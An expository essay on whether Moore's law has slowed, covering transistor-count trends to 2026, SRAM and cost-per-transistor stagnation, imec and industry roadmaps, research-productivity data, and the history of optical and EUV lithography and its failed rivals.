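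The return to trend was also due in large part to what Intel chose to put on the chip. In 1998 its 300 MHz Celeron had 7.5 million transistors. A version released a couple of months later had 19 million because Intel had moved the cache onto the same piece of silicon. By 2001 most of the transistors in a Pentium 4 were in the cache. A chip's date also depends on which milestone is used. A 16-kilobit memory chip dates from 1976 if measured by when it became available, but from 1983 if measured by when shipments peaked.

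### Has the trend slowed by 2026?

In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His graph shows the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's general-purpose processors (CPUs) from 1975 to 2025, and compares a line fitted to these averages with one that doubles every two years. He used data from the Processor Database, a public collection of data on CPUs and graphics chips (GPUs) that grew out of his work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released it a month later, on 17 November 2026 (*MIT processor database just released*, 2026).

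An analysis of a different set of chips found no clear slowdown. *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports a machine-run regression on Wikipedia's table of microprocessors, which gives a doubling time of 2.12 years for 1970 to 2026 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.20). Splitting the data at 2009 gives a doubling time of 2.08 years for the earlier chips and 2.44 years for the later ones, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

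An automated analysis is less trustworthy than a curated database, but well-known chips support this one's headline figure. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion transistors, which is about 25 doublings in the 52 years since Intel's first microprocessor, or one every 2.06 years. The result depends heavily on the chip chosen, however. Each eight-core die (a single piece of silicon) in AMD's 2024 desktop processors has about 8.3 billion transistors, which gives a doubling time of 2.43 years from the same starting point.

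The two chips differ because Apple's includes a large graphics processor, while AMD's die contains little besides CPU cores and cache. Wikipedia's table mixes phone chips, server processors that combine several dies, and chips like Apple's. It can list only chips with published transistor counts, and companies tend to publish counts for the products they most want to promote. Intel has left them out of its processor summaries since late 1999, as Tuomi noted. The table therefore probably overrepresents the largest chips, which can stay on trend by growing in area or by adding functions that used to be handled elsewhere. Koomey's average, however, gives a cheap laptop processor the same weight as a server processor, so it falls if manufacturers simply launch more small models.

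The statistical evidence is also weaker than "no significant slowdown" suggests. The confidence interval for the doubling time after 2009 runs from 1.96 to 3.24 years, and the upper end would be a severe slowdown. The test cannot rule that out because the data are so scattered that any change in slope is hard to detect. The typical CPU has probably fallen behind a two-year doubling, while the largest chips have stayed close to it. Growth in area will not keep them there for long, since standard lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. Larger products already join several dies together.

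### Memory cells and the cost of a transistor

Memory has stalled more visibly than logic. The standard SRAM cell, used in processor caches, stores one bit in six transistors. TSMC's densest cell covered 0.021 square micrometres in its 2020 generation, N5, and stayed the same size in the main version of its 2023 generation. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* also lists memory-cell area as stable for the 2023 generation. The nanosheet generation of 2025 reduced the cell to about 0.0175 square micrometres. That is a 17% reduction in five years, whereas halving every two years would have reduced the area by more than 80%.

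Logic cells became smaller partly because designers removed fins from their transistors. The densest memory cells already used a single fin per transistor, so they could not shrink this way. Small random differences between transistors also make a tiny cell likely to lose its bit at low voltage. Cache fills much of a modern processor, so memory cells that stop shrinking limit the chip's average density.

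The other weak point is cost, the subject of Moore's original argument. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a given area of silicon divided by the number of transistors in that area. If a new generation fits 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area and processing costs 1.4 times as much, each transistor becomes about 12% cheaper. If processing also costs 1.6 times as much, the saving disappears. The economist Kenneth Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), estimated that the cost had historically fallen by 20 to 30% a year and found evidence that the decline had slowed. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost of a transistor had stopped falling after the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Holt, then Intel's head of manufacturing, wrote in *Moore's Law* (2016) that the law had brought ever greater "capability, affordability, and availability",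 of which affordability is now the most doubtful.

Prices don't settle the matter, because economists disagree about how to measure them. The official US index tracks the price of each chip model over time. Intel used to cut the prices of old models when new ones appeared, and the index recorded the cuts. From the mid-2000s Intel mostly left list prices alone, so the index barely moved even when a new model offered far more performance for the same money. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, 2015) instead compared the launch prices of new models, adjusted for performance. It found declines of more than 40% a year around 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10% a year. Flamm's quality-adjusted estimates show a marked slowdown after the early 2000s.

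Estimates of how fast chip prices have fallen depend on how performance is measured. An index that fully counts extra processor cores shows faster price declines than one that gives them little weight, and many programs cannot use all the cores. Neither kind of index measures manufacturing cost, because Intel's prices include its profit margin. The evidence on cost per transistor is more direct, and it points to a slowdown.

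### The roadmap to 2038

imec's plans for the next 15 years were the subject of two articles in mid-2026. The names of the generations (N2, A14, A10, A7, A5, A3 and A2) no longer correspond to any physical dimension, although they sound like lengths: N2 stands for two nanometres and A3 for three ångströms, or 0.3 nanometres. The CFET becomes practical at A7, and A3 follows by 2038, according to Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives the dimensions that matter. The spacing between transistor gates, which largely sets the width of a logic cell, falls from 48 nanometres at N2 to 39 at A3. The height of the cell falls from about 132 nanometres to about 50.

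The product of gate spacing and cell height is planned to fall from 6,336 square nanometres in 2026 to 1,950 in 2038, which would make logic 3.25 times as dense. That is one doubling every seven years. Doubling every two years would make it 64 times as dense over the same period. Most of the planned improvement comes from reducing the cell height, which depends on stacking one transistor of each pair on the other. Narrower gate spacing contributes only a factor of 1.23.

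More stacking could increase this gain. Imec's CMOS 2.0 plan would build processors from stacked layers, with dense logic made on the most advanced process and cache on a cheaper one, partly because memory cells have stopped shrinking. If every chip had two full layers of logic by 2038, the gain would reach 6.5-fold, which is still only one doubling every 4.4 years.

The dates are uncertain. Another imec roadmap, which Mujtaba describes, marks the end of development rather than the start of production, yet it puts A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040. Earlier forecasts have missed too. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that the 2015 edition of the industry's international roadmap expected that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical by 2021, and that manufacturers would then stack them vertically. The limit came later than that, but the industry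 does now plan to stack transistors.

Printing finer features makes each transistor cheaper because more transistors share nearly the same processing steps. Stacking a second layer of logic requires repeating most of those steps, so the number of transistors in a package can keep rising long after the cost of each one has stopped falling.

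## How an industry roadmap and rising research effort kept chips on schedule

Over the long run, transistor counts have grown steadily, though the inventions behind them have arrived much less regularly. One explanation is that chipmakers and their suppliers agreed on a schedule and worked to meet it. Another is that the industry kept up the pace by hiring more researchers for each successive doubling. The writer Kevin Kelly, like Kurzweil, believes instead that the trend comes mainly from the technology itself and would have appeared without a plan.

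### Competition set the pace before the roadmaps

Moore told Mollick in 2005 that he didn't think anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. The early trend also looks smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 chart contains no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he found hardly any products from those years that came close to what factories could make. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the chart in two popular articles in 1977 without mentioning the gap, so readers saw what looked like almost 20 years of unbroken growth.

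Mollick dates the steady pace to the late 1970s, when memory chips became a standard product and Japanese companies entered the market. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government ran a research programme with five electronics companies and paid a quarter of a billion dollars, 40% of the cost. The results showed in the 64-kilobit generation of chips. American manufacturers used that generation to try out techniques they would need for the next one, and were delayed. Their Japanese rivals mostly improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory.

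Manufacturing costs fell quickly as output rose, so the first company to sell a new memory chip could cut its price while latecomers still had high costs. Before Japanese companies entered the market, delays at a few American companies could postpone a whole generation. Afterwards, there was usually a rival with a different design that was not delayed. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from five generations and found that density doubled about every 26 months. The trend accounted for 76% of the variation, which is a good fit but far from perfectly regular. Competition explains why no company could fall far behind this pace, but it doesn't explain why density doubled every 26 months rather than every 40.

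### How the roadmaps worked, 1992 to 2016

Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at Forty*, recalled a 1964 panel at which industry executives made forecasts for ten years ahead. One expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates (basic switching circuits) a year. Another expected 250,000 gates on each wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once, and a third expected a wafer to cost $10. Together these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000. Nobody had checked whether the numbers were consistent, and the forecast of output turned out to be far too low.

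Consistent numbers became more important as chipmakers came to rely on outside suppliers. A company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, has to start developing a new model years before any chipmaker can use it. It also needs several customers to recover its costs, and its machine is useless if the matching chemicals and inspection tools aren't ready. According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Intel's dependence on such suppliers led Moore and his associates to promote Moore's law throughout the industry and establish the roadmaps.

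The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, held its first roadmap workshop in 1992. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes how participants in a roadmap agree on performance targets, alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research. The association published full roadmaps in 1994 and 1997. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined the effort.

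The core of the roadmap was a set of tables that looked about 15 years ahead. Each column was a year, and each row was something engineers would have to achieve by then, such as a line width or the thickness of an insulating layer. The usual target for a new generation was lines 0.7 times as wide as before, which halves the area of a transistor because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. White cells marked targets that manufacturers could already meet or were close to meeting. Yellow cells marked targets for which engineers knew a solution they could manufacture. Red cells marked targets for which they knew of none, and engineers called this area the "red brick wall". Toolmakers used the tables to work out what chipmakers would want to buy and when, and research laboratories used the red cells to choose problems. Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, said that the roadmap specified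 the performance wanted from new materials, "and by which date".

Chipmakers often beat the roadmap's dates. The 1994 edition scheduled 180-nanometre lines for 2001. The 1997 edition moved them to 1999, and the leading companies met the earlier date. Moore explained that once everyone recognised a rhythm of one generation every three years, companies switched to two years to get ahead of one another. The published schedule therefore worked more as a minimum than as a target, because a company that only kept to it had to expect its rivals to be ahead.

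The international roadmap ended with its 2015 edition, which appeared in 2016. The engineering association IEEE runs a successor, and imec publishes its own plans, but neither has quite the same role. By 2016 only four companies, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, were still developing the most advanced chips, and GlobalFoundries stopped in 2018. The remaining three can settle most of their plans with suppliers directly.

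### Was Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy?

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it. He complained that researchers had treated the law as a "natural trajectory", studying its effects and ignoring its causes. Mody (2016), in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*, also views the law this way, and emphasises how much money and how many people and institutions the industry needed to fulfil it. In his account, those needs reshaped American science, pushing universities towards short-term commercial work and interdisciplinary research.

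In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it left the curve. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, said it was "about human belief", because people put energy into what they think possible. The lithography specialist Chris Mack argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that nothing about the law was inevitable.

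This testimony is convincing for the years after the mid-1980s, when the industry had come to identify its pace with Moore's law, but much weaker for the years before. Lécuyer writes that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and outcompete other companies, which is hard to reconcile with Moore's recollection that nobody paid attention to his 1975 forecast. Both accounts could be right if Moore had the ambition early and the rest of the industry adopted it later, but then the prophecy cannot explain the first 15 or 20 years of the trend.

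A shared schedule tells engineers which problem to solve by which year and gives suppliers the confidence to invest, but belief in the schedule is not enough if the problem has no solution. In 1975 Moore showed how silly extrapolation could be by extending the growth trend of silicon wafers, which gave a diameter of nearly two metres by 2000. Manufacturers reached 300 millimetres, although they had the same kind of incentive to enlarge wafers as to shrink transistors.

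### Trends that began without a target

Kelly argued against the prophecy theory in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), mainly on the basis of timing. The density of data on magnetic disks began to grow exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's first paper. DNA sequencing was becoming exponentially cheaper while reviewers were telling the biophysicist Rob Carlson that they knew of no evidence for it. Kelly also relies on Kurzweil's chart. The chart's prewar part is doubtful, but Kelly's argument needs only the rapid postwar fall in the cost of computing, which also began before anyone had set a target.

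Kelly also argues that belief is not enough, since investors wanted solar panels and batteries to improve like chips, and neither did. Solar no longer supports that argument, because the price of solar modules fell more than 200-fold between 1976 and 2019, in a roughly exponential decline that was already under way when Kelly wrote. It does support his wider claim, because solar manufacturers had no common roadmap until about 2010. Bits&Chips reports a similar view from the chip executive Wally Rhines, who expects the cost of a switch to keep falling as total production grows, whatever method engineers use.

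Kelly's examples of exponential progress all involve miniaturisation. Smaller transistors were cheaper, faster and used less power, whereas larger aircraft or buildings need proportionally more energy. This plausibly explains why chips improved exponentially and steel did not, but it does not explain the exact pace well. Kelly accepts that money, competition and regulation can change the pace. He quotes the disk engineer Mark Kryder, who thought that a doubling every year or two happens because companies need that long to design, test and launch a product, and most engineers can deliver a factor of two in that time.

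Kelly thinks engineers would have seen "chips improving exponentially as constant linear effort is applied" even if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Data on research spending make it possible to test directly whether the effort was constant.

### Eighteen times the research effort

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as the growth rate that each researcher produces:

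research productivity = growth rate of transistor density / effective number of researchers

For the numerator, Bloom and colleagues used growth of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years when compounded continuously. For the denominator, according to their 2017 working paper, they divided the industry's research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If companies spend $500 million and the average income is $50,000, that counts as 10,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided that they earn less.

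The data cover 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the assumed growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Over 43 years this is

ln 18 / 43 = 0.067

or a little under 7% a year. (The published figure is 6.8%, since the exact rise was slightly more than 18-fold.) Research effort had to double about every ten years to keep Moore's law going.

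The result depends on which spending counts:

| Research spending included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× | 6.8% |
| Weighted by each company's share of patents in semiconductors | 8× | 4.8% |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip companies at half weight | 11× | 5.6% |
| Broad count, with the same companies at half weight | 26× | 7.6% |

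Intel's research spending alone rose by a factor of 347, but this is a poor measure of research across the chip industry. Intel was a start-up with 0.4% of the industry's research budget in 1971, so the increase mostly reflects the growth of one company.

Several things could make the fall look steeper than it was. Some early research may be missing from company accounts. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the useful results. If output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, a value Bloom and colleagues tried, the 18-fold fall shrinks to about ninefold. Research budgets also paid for things that transistor density doesn't measure, such as new processor designs and a wider range of products. The patent weights only partly correct for this, which is a reason to take the eightfold estimate seriously. On the other hand,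 the calculation assumes constant 35% growth, so any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the whole comparison. It counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times. The next doubling had to add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it needed more people. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But the cycle claim is about exponential growth, so their comparison is the right one for testing it. Contrary to what Kelly supposed, constant effort did not produce that growth, since even the lowest estimate has effort rising eightfold.

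Kurzweil's argument accounts for this, since he expected people to spend more on computing as it became more useful. Spending did rise, but it cannot rise at this rate forever. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and research effort on chips by 6.8%, chip research's share of the economy doubles every 12 years.

### The cost of a leading factory

Factories and equipment cost more than research. In 2024 TSMC spent about $30 billion on them and about $6 billion on research. In January 2026 it planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, up from about $41 billion in 2025, largely to meet demand for AI chips. Its Arizona plan, as announced in 2025, was to spend $165 billion on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, or at most about $27 billion per factory.

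Suppose a factory costs $25 billion, processes 50,000 wafers a month and is depreciated over five years. Depreciation alone then adds more than $8,000 to the cost of each wafer, before materials, power and staff. Running the factory at half capacity would double that. Only a company with enormous sales can take the risk, and this has reduced the number of competitors as much as any technical problem has.

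Bloom and colleagues leave out capital spending, which is a poor measure of how hard progress has become because companies also build factories just to sell more chips. The 18-fold rise in research effort therefore covers only part of what it now costs to sustain Moore's law.

### If investment slows

In Kelly's account, less money would lengthen the doubling time, but progress would remain exponential until miniaturisation reached its physical limits. Under the prophecy theory, progress could instead stop abruptly. If chipmakers stopped expecting the next generation to be profitable, suppliers would stop preparing tools for it, and it might never arrive, even if it were physically possible.

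The research data imply a gradual slowdown. Assume that each doubling of density makes the next one harder by a fixed percentage. Effort rose 18-fold over 21.5 doublings, so each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before. Now freeze research effort at its present level, starting from a doubling time of two years. The doubling time t years later is

doubling time = 2 × (1 + 0.067 × t)

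If the number of researchers stays fixed, the time it takes for density to double reaches four years after 15 years. In the first ten years density rises about 14-fold, compared with 32-fold at the old pace. Density keeps rising without limit, but the growth is no longer exponential and does not return to its old rate.

The years since 2016 offer a rough check, although spending has risen. Intel had planned to sell 10-nanometre chips in 2016 but did not ship them in large numbers until 2019. TSMC overtook it, much as Japanese companies had overtaken the Americans in memory, and the largest chips stayed close to the trend. Progress continued after the international roadmap ended, which counts against the strongest version of the prophecy theory. But TSMC began volume production of its successive major generations in 2018, 2020, late 2022 and late 2025, so the gaps widened from two years to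 about three while its annual capital spending roughly quadrupled. The research data would lead one to expect rising costs for slower progress, which are difficult to reconcile with a trend that depends only on belief.

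## Optical lithography and the replacements that failed or came late

Finer printing has produced most of the growth in transistor counts, and for most of the industry's history chipmakers have printed with visible or ultraviolet light. Experts have confidently forecast the end of that method since 1977. The replacement that entered factories in 2019 was about 14 years behind its original schedule, and several rivals never entered factories at all. Lithography therefore shows that whether an old technology reaches its limit where people expect is a separate question from whether a successor is ready when it does, though the cycle claim tends to combine the two.

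### How light prints a circuit

A manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens projects a reduced image of the mask onto the resist. Developing the resist leaves part of it behind as a stencil for the next step. The manufacturer repeats the process dozens of times, and each layer has to line up with the one below.

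Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, which blurs fine detail. The width of the narrowest line that a machine can print is

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and in air it cannot exceed 1. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the mask, the angle of the lighting and process control. For evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, the optical minimum for k₁ is 0.25, and good factories reach about 0.28.

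Chipmakers have used light of 193 nanometres since the early 2000s. The best lenses working in air have a numerical aperture of 0.93, so with k₁ at 0.28 the finest line is 0.28 × 193 / 0.93, or 58 nanometres. Filling the gap between lens and wafer with water raises the aperture to 1.35 and reduces the finest line to 40 nanometres. Even a perfect process, with k₁ at 0.25, would only reduce it to 36 nanometres.

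A wider lens has a cost, because it leaves less room for error in focusing:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Depth of focus is how far the wafer's surface can be from the plane of best focus before the image blurs. Doubling the aperture halves the line width but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. This loss of depth was the main reason experts in the late 1970s thought optical lithography was near its end.

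### The limit that kept moving

For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, the economist Henderson (1994) collected data on every commercial development project in lithography machines between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people who had worked on them. She describes the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography.

In 1977 experts put k₁ at about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture at 0.167. With the 436-nanometre light then in use, the formula gives lines of 2.6 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Experts doubted that wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometres would be usable, which put the final limit at about 1.4 microns. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but the i-line is a mercury lamp's 365-nanometre light, which would have put the limit at 2.2 microns.) The experts expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over before 1990.

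The figure of 0.167 looked like a law of optics. Semiconductor manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the line width, and k₂ was 0.5. Setting one formula equal to three times the other gives

0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × 1.0 × wavelength / aperture

aperture = 0.5 / 3 = 0.167

The wavelength cancels out, so by this reasoning no light source would allow a wider lens. But the 3, the ratio of depth of focus to line width, came from factory practice. As their machines approached the supposed limit, manufacturers spent more time controlling focus, and by the early 1990s the leading ones could work with a depth of focus equal to the line width. With a ratio of 1 instead of 3, the largest aperture becomes 0.5.

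Two other assumptions failed at about the same time. The dominant machines of 1974 to 1980 formed their images with mirrors, and mirror systems with an aperture above 0.167 were very hard to build. Machines with glass lenses, which could go higher, came out in 1978. Experts considered lens-making a mature science until the Japanese optics companies Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances that Western rivals took years to match. Meanwhile, better resists and process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.43 and k₁ at 0.5, 240-nanometre light can print lines 0.28 microns wide, a fifth of the supposed limit.

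Henderson argues that after years of small refinements, people took their assumptions about lenses, resists and customers for granted, and so mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The formula was correct, but the experts put the wrong numbers into it, some of which reflected customary practice rather than physical limits.

Her paper contains one more example, which she could not have recognised when she wrote it. In 1994 experts placed the limit at about 0.20 microns and expected a replacement at the leading edge within three or four years. Optical machines held the leading edge for another 25. The gains between 1977 and 2007, when the first lens with an aperture of 1.35 came out, break down like this:

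| | 1977 | 2007 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3× |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1× |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.28 | 3.6× |
| Finest line, one exposure | 2,610 nm | 40 nm | 65× |

Experts in 1977 thought using a shorter wavelength was the only practical way to print finer lines, but it turned out to contribute the least. The width of the finest line halved about every five years for three decades.

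In 1994 Henderson's chart of line width against research effort looked like the late part of an S-curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites her study as evidence that such flattening does not last. This goes a little further than Henderson, who argued that nobody could calculate the limit in advance. Optical lithography did have a limit, set partly by the minimum of 0.25 for k₁. But an S-curve fitted with the 1977 estimate would have put it at 1.4 microns, which was 36 times too high, since the lens of 2007 could print 40 nanometres.

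### Water, and more than one exposure

Around 2000 the industry planned to move from 193-nanometre light to 157, but immersion lithography, which uses 193-nanometre light in water, "killed" the 157-nanometre programme (Nanowerk, 2014). The ratio of wavelength to aperture is 169 nanometres for 157-nanometre light with an aperture of 0.93, and 143 nanometres for 193-nanometre light in water. Immersion also let chipmakers keep most of their existing lasers, resists and lens materials. ASML, the Dutch company that now dominates the market for lithography machines, built its first immersion machine in 2003 and its first for volume production in 2006.

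The official roadmap had been no better a guide. *So many options, so little time*, in Semiconductor Digest, reported that the 1999 edition proposed up to five technologies for printing 100-nanometre features and seven for 70-nanometre ones, more than any equipment maker could afford to develop. The candidates included projected beams of electrons, projected beams of ions, X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light. Optical machines ended up printing both generations.

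Below 40 nanometres a single exposure was no longer enough, so manufacturers turned to multiple patterning. One method splits a dense pattern between two masks, each printing every second line, which doubles the spacing that each exposure has to resolve. A related method grows thin walls on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two features for every one printed. Doing this twice leaves four. With such methods TSMC's 2018 generation had wires 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre, although a single exposure with water can manage about 80.

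Optical lithography was still improving, but each improvement now made manufacturing more complex. Each additional patterning pass can add a mask, an exposure and several etching steps, and any misalignment between passes shows up in the finished pattern. Intel's managers blamed the long delay to its 10-nanometre chips partly on the number of passes that some layers needed.

### Extreme ultraviolet light, planned for 2005

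Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, dates the underlying research to 1981. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early images in 1986 to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe he had made them. That year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a similar system to the US government, whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 microns. Chip features shrank past that size in about 2003. The experts of the 1980s therefore underestimated both how long optical lithography would remain usable and how small chip features would need to be.

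In 1992 Intel approved a $200 million programme, and by 2001 a group of chipmakers and US government laboratories had a full-scale prototype. Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001) said that existing technology would probably reach its physical limits within a few years. Sandia National Laboratories, which assembled the prototype, expected processors made with EUV light to run at up to 10 GHz in 2005–2006. (The 10 GHz never came either, for reasons unrelated to lithography.)

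EUV light entered high-volume manufacturing in 2019, according to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*. That was 13 or 14 years after the planned date, and nearly four decades after the research began.

Almost everything absorbs light of this wavelength, including air and glass, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser vaporises 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light that hits them, and the light reflects roughly 11 times between source and wafer, which leaves about 2% of it (0.7¹¹). The source therefore has to be extremely powerful, or each wafer takes too long. The machines that ASML delivered around 2010 had sources of about 10 watts. Factories needed around 250, and reaching that took most of the decade.

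By 2019, EUV's lead over immersion lithography had shrunk. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than 193-nanometre light, but the first production machines had a numerical aperture of 0.33, against 1.35 for immersion. The ratio of wavelength to aperture therefore fell only from 143 nanometres to 41, a gain of 3.5 times in one exposure. Multiple patterning had already improved immersion's resolution by a factor of two to four. EUV's main advantage in 2019 was simplicity, since one exposure could do the work of three or four, and that advantage looked short-lived. Hogan (2019), in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is*, reported from that year's main conference that some wiring layers might soon need finer detail than a single EUV exposure could print.

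If progress follows stacked S-curves, a successor that arrives 14 years late should leave a large gap in the trend. Transistor counts show no gap of that size, because immersion and multiple patterning filled most of it. The successor came later than expected, but the incumbent's limit was also higher than expected, and the two errors happened to cancel. That was good for chipmakers, but it makes the cycle harder to use for predicting dates.

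It is also debatable whether EUV lithography is a different technology, because it still projects an image of a mask onto resist. Until 1993 its developers called it soft X-ray projection lithography, and under that name someone could fairly say that X-rays replaced light in 2019. VerWey reports that they changed the name partly to associate it with ultraviolet lithography, which worked, rather than X-ray lithography, "which didn't work".

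### High-aperture machines in 2026

The current step raises the numerical aperture (NA) of EUV machines from 0.33 to 0.55, for a resolution of eight nanometres. In *EUV lithography systems*, ASML planned for these "High NA" machines to reach volume manufacturing in 2025–2026, and they have just about met that date. ASML announced in July, in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), that Intel was shipping laptop processors with some layers printed by these machines.

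The milestone is limited because the processor doesn't need the new High NA machines. Intel has qualified the same layers on the older EUV machines, with matching yields, according to The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, puts the price of each new machine at $380 million. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High NA machines, a total that ASML (2026) says includes tests and research as well as products.

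Other chipmakers are moving more slowly. Samsung plans to use the machines for memory chips by 2028, and TrendForce cites reports that SK hynix has the same target. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that TSMC played down the near-term value of High NA for years, then committed in September to using it in volume from 2030.

Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 brings back the old trade-off with focus, cutting the depth of focus by a factor of 2.8. To keep the light at workable angles, the optics also shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. One exposure therefore covers only about 429 square millimetres, half the usual area, and a large AI chip has to be stitched together from two exposures. Chipmakers can again change the parts around the lens as well as the lens itself. In a joint announcement with ASML (2026), TSMC proposed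 moving from six-inch to 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033.

### Replacements that never took over

X-ray lithography was the most expensive of the failures. Its wavelength of about one nanometre promised far finer lines than visible or ultraviolet light, and IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on it by 1994. According to SemiWiki, it failed for three reasons. It needed a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, as its light source. There was no practical lens for the X-rays, so the mask had to be the same size as the finished pattern and made on a fragile membrane. And the case for it depended on the belief that optical machines could not print lines narrower than 0.25 microns. VerWey reports that IBM and NTT gave up when they judged the mask problems unsolvable. IBM's programme had ended by about 2000, when manufacturers were already selling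 chips with 0.18-micron lines printed with ultraviolet light.

Electron beams had an even longer head start. Pease recounts that researchers had used them to draw lines narrower than 100 nanometres by 1960 and 10-nanometre features three years later. But they are slow, because a beam writes a pattern point by point. A wafer 300 millimetres across contains about 700 trillion squares ten nanometres wide, and a beam that wrote a billion of them a second would need eight days. Lithography machines print more than a hundred wafers an hour. The industry still uses electron beams to make the masks for those machines.

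Pease draws the lesson that a new technology must be ten times better than the old one to displace it. A simple calculation shows why a smaller lead is rarely enough. If a newcomer starts out A times better and the incumbent doubles every D years, the lead disappears after

D × log₂ A years

A technology that doubles in performance every two years overcomes a rival's tenfold lead in 6.6 years if the rival does not improve. Most of the proposed replacements for optical lithography took longer than that to get from the laboratory to a factory.

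IBM ended its main project to build a Josephson-junction computer in 1983, after concluding that silicon would have closed too much of the gap by the time a product was ready. A Josephson junction is a pair of superconductors separated by a very thin insulator, and it can switch in a few trillionths of a second while using almost no power. IBM hoped to build a mainframe with a cycle time of a few nanoseconds at most. Its large machine of the late 1970s, the 3033, took 57 nanoseconds, but by the time the project ended, its 3081 had cut that to 26. The Josephson computer would also have had to sit in liquid helium at about four degrees above absolute zero, and IBM had trouble making a fast memory chip to go with the logic. Japanese laboratories carried on and built a small working computer at the end of the decade, but nobody sold one.

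Gallium arsenide was also attractive for its speed, because in weak electric fields electrons move through it about five times as fast as through silicon. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used it for the Cray-3, which ran at nearly 500 MHz. His company placed only one machine, at a research centre in Colorado in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide has no stable natural oxide to insulate a gate, which ruled out the cheap and dense CMOS circuits that silicon allows, and its wafers are small and brittle. In 1996 Digital Equipment Corporation sold a single-chip silicon processor that ran at 500 MHz. Gallium arsenide still has a large market in radio amplifiers for mobile phones.

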